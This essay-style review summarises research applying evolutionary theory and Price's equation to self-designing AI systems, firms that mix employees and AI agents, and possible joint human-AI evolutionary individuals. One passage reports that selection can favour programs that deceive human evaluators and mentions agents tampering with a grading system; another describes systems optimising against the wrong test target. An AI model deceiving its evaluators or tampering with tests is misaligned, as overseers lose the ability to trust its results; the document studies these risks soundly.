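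*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) considers AI systems that design their own successors. It represents all possible programs as an endless tree, with each program's possible successors on the branches above it. Each program determines how likely it is to propose each successor. Humans decide how much computing power to give its descendants, and this amount is the program's fitness. The programs can't communicate or adjust their designs in response to one another or to humans.

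In this model, a program's immediate fitness is a poor predictor of its long-run success. Suppose program A has a fitness of 4 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2.

| | Program A's line | Program B's line |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| After one generation | 4 | 2 |
| After two generations | 4 | 4 |
| After three generations | 4 | 8 |
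| After ten generations | 4 | 1,024 |

Harris calls a line's long-run growth factor its lineage exponent, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. He finds that average fitness need not rise, and can fall towards zero, because programs may design successors worse than themselves.

He then assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself. Under these assumptions, fitness converges to the highest value that the tree allows the population to reach. Copying without variation prevents a good design from being lost here, though it would end selection if every program did it.

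A program with high fitness may still be bad for humans. Harris shows that if real usefulness and deceiving human evaluators both add to a program's fitness, evolution selects for both. He suggests basing reproduction on objective tasks instead of human judgement. This would help against systems that charm or mislead a judge. But the OpenAI agents tampered with a grading system, so objective tests also need protection from the systems that take them.

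Harris's account has only one level of selection, because his programs neither contain members nor belong to larger collectives. One could add a level by treating each program as a collective of running copies. Human decisions about computing power would then affect both how many copies run and how many successors engineers can train.

A companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), compares three ways a population can adjust to a new environment. In Darwinian evolution, each lineage keeps its behaviour and the better-adapted lineages grow. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they learn. In agent-directed evolution, individuals also produce several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best.

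Agent-directed evolution is the fastest and Darwinian evolution is the slowest when learning is effective enough. In Price's equation, Darwinian evolution works through the selection term, while inherited learning adds to the transmission term. A population of AI systems might therefore change quickly even if every lineage left the same number of successors.

If the systems test their variants against the wrong target, producing more variants only brings them to that target sooner, even as their test results keep improving. Lo and Zhao find that natural selection can eventually correct this because it acts on actual outcomes, not test results, but the correction may be slow.

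### Firms and families that include AI

Harré's *From Firms to Computation* (2025) applies Price's equation to firms, which are collectives whose members here include both employees and AI agents. The trait is a member's performance, and a member's fitness could be the number of positions of its kind in the firm a year later. In the ordinary two-level equation, the first term then compares firms, and the second compares members within each firm.

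Harré splits the second term into one covariance among people and another among AI agents. He adds one term relating people's fitness to the AI agents' performance and another relating the agents' fitness to people's performance. A firm could use these added terms to find out, for example, whether employees with better AI agents are more likely to keep their jobs.

But his equation can miss the change most people would expect AI to cause. Suppose there is one firm, with two people, each with a performance of 0, and two AI agents, each with a performance of 1. A year later it has two people and six agents, so average performance has risen from 0.5 to 0.75.

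All of Harré's terms are zero because there is only one firm and no variation among the people or among the agents. The ordinary equation correctly gives a rise of 0.25, which is the covariance across all four members (0.5) divided by their average fitness (2). An equation that keeps people and agents separate would need a term for the difference between the two kinds of member, and would need to weight each kind by its share of the firm.

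Harré's framework is closest to MLS1, because the equation balances only if a firm's fitness is the average fitness of its members. MLS2 would require firms to produce daughter firms. Rainey observes that businesses vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense, and he thinks AI could change this.

He asks more broadly when humans and AI could together form a new evolutionary individual. He calls such a transition "autogenic" because AI would have come from within the human lineage. He considers three arrangements.

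| Arrangement | What reproduces | Would human and AI have joint offspring? |
|---|---|---|
| People depend on lasting AI systems | People | No |
| AI lineages reproduce and form partnerships with people | People and AI | Only if the partners come to reproduce together |
| Children inherit AI from their parents | People, each with an AI system derived from their parents' | Yes |

Rainey thinks the clearest candidate is the last arrangement, in which institutions would give every child an AI system derived from those its parents used, including what those systems had learned. If some pairs of person and AI left more children than others, and the children's pairs resembled their parents', selection could act on the pairs without AI entering anyone's DNA. A rule from outside could be enough to start the process, as with the externally imposed reproduction of early cell groups.

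The resemblance might be weak, however. Lo and Zhao estimate that AI could go through 25 to 120 cycles of training and deployment in one human generation. If companies replaced the underlying model each time, a child's system might have little in common with the one the child's parents used at the same age. Any resemblance would then depend on personal data and settings that survived all those replacements and still affected how well the pair did.

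Firms could reproduce much faster than families. Rainey suggests that a business might store its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system, which people could then copy to a new place with new staff. The new business would resemble its parent even if the two shared no employees. People who followed the AI system's routines would be more likely to get and keep jobs there. He warns that humans might end up like mitochondria, which are essential to the cell but have lost most of their genes and much of their independence.

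Rainey acknowledges that this is speculative. Some evidence for it could also be misleading, because firms with no common parent would become more alike if they bought the same AI system. To find MLS2, a researcher would have to trace new firms to the firms they came from, then check whether firms with certain inherited routines left more daughter firms or survived longer than the rest.
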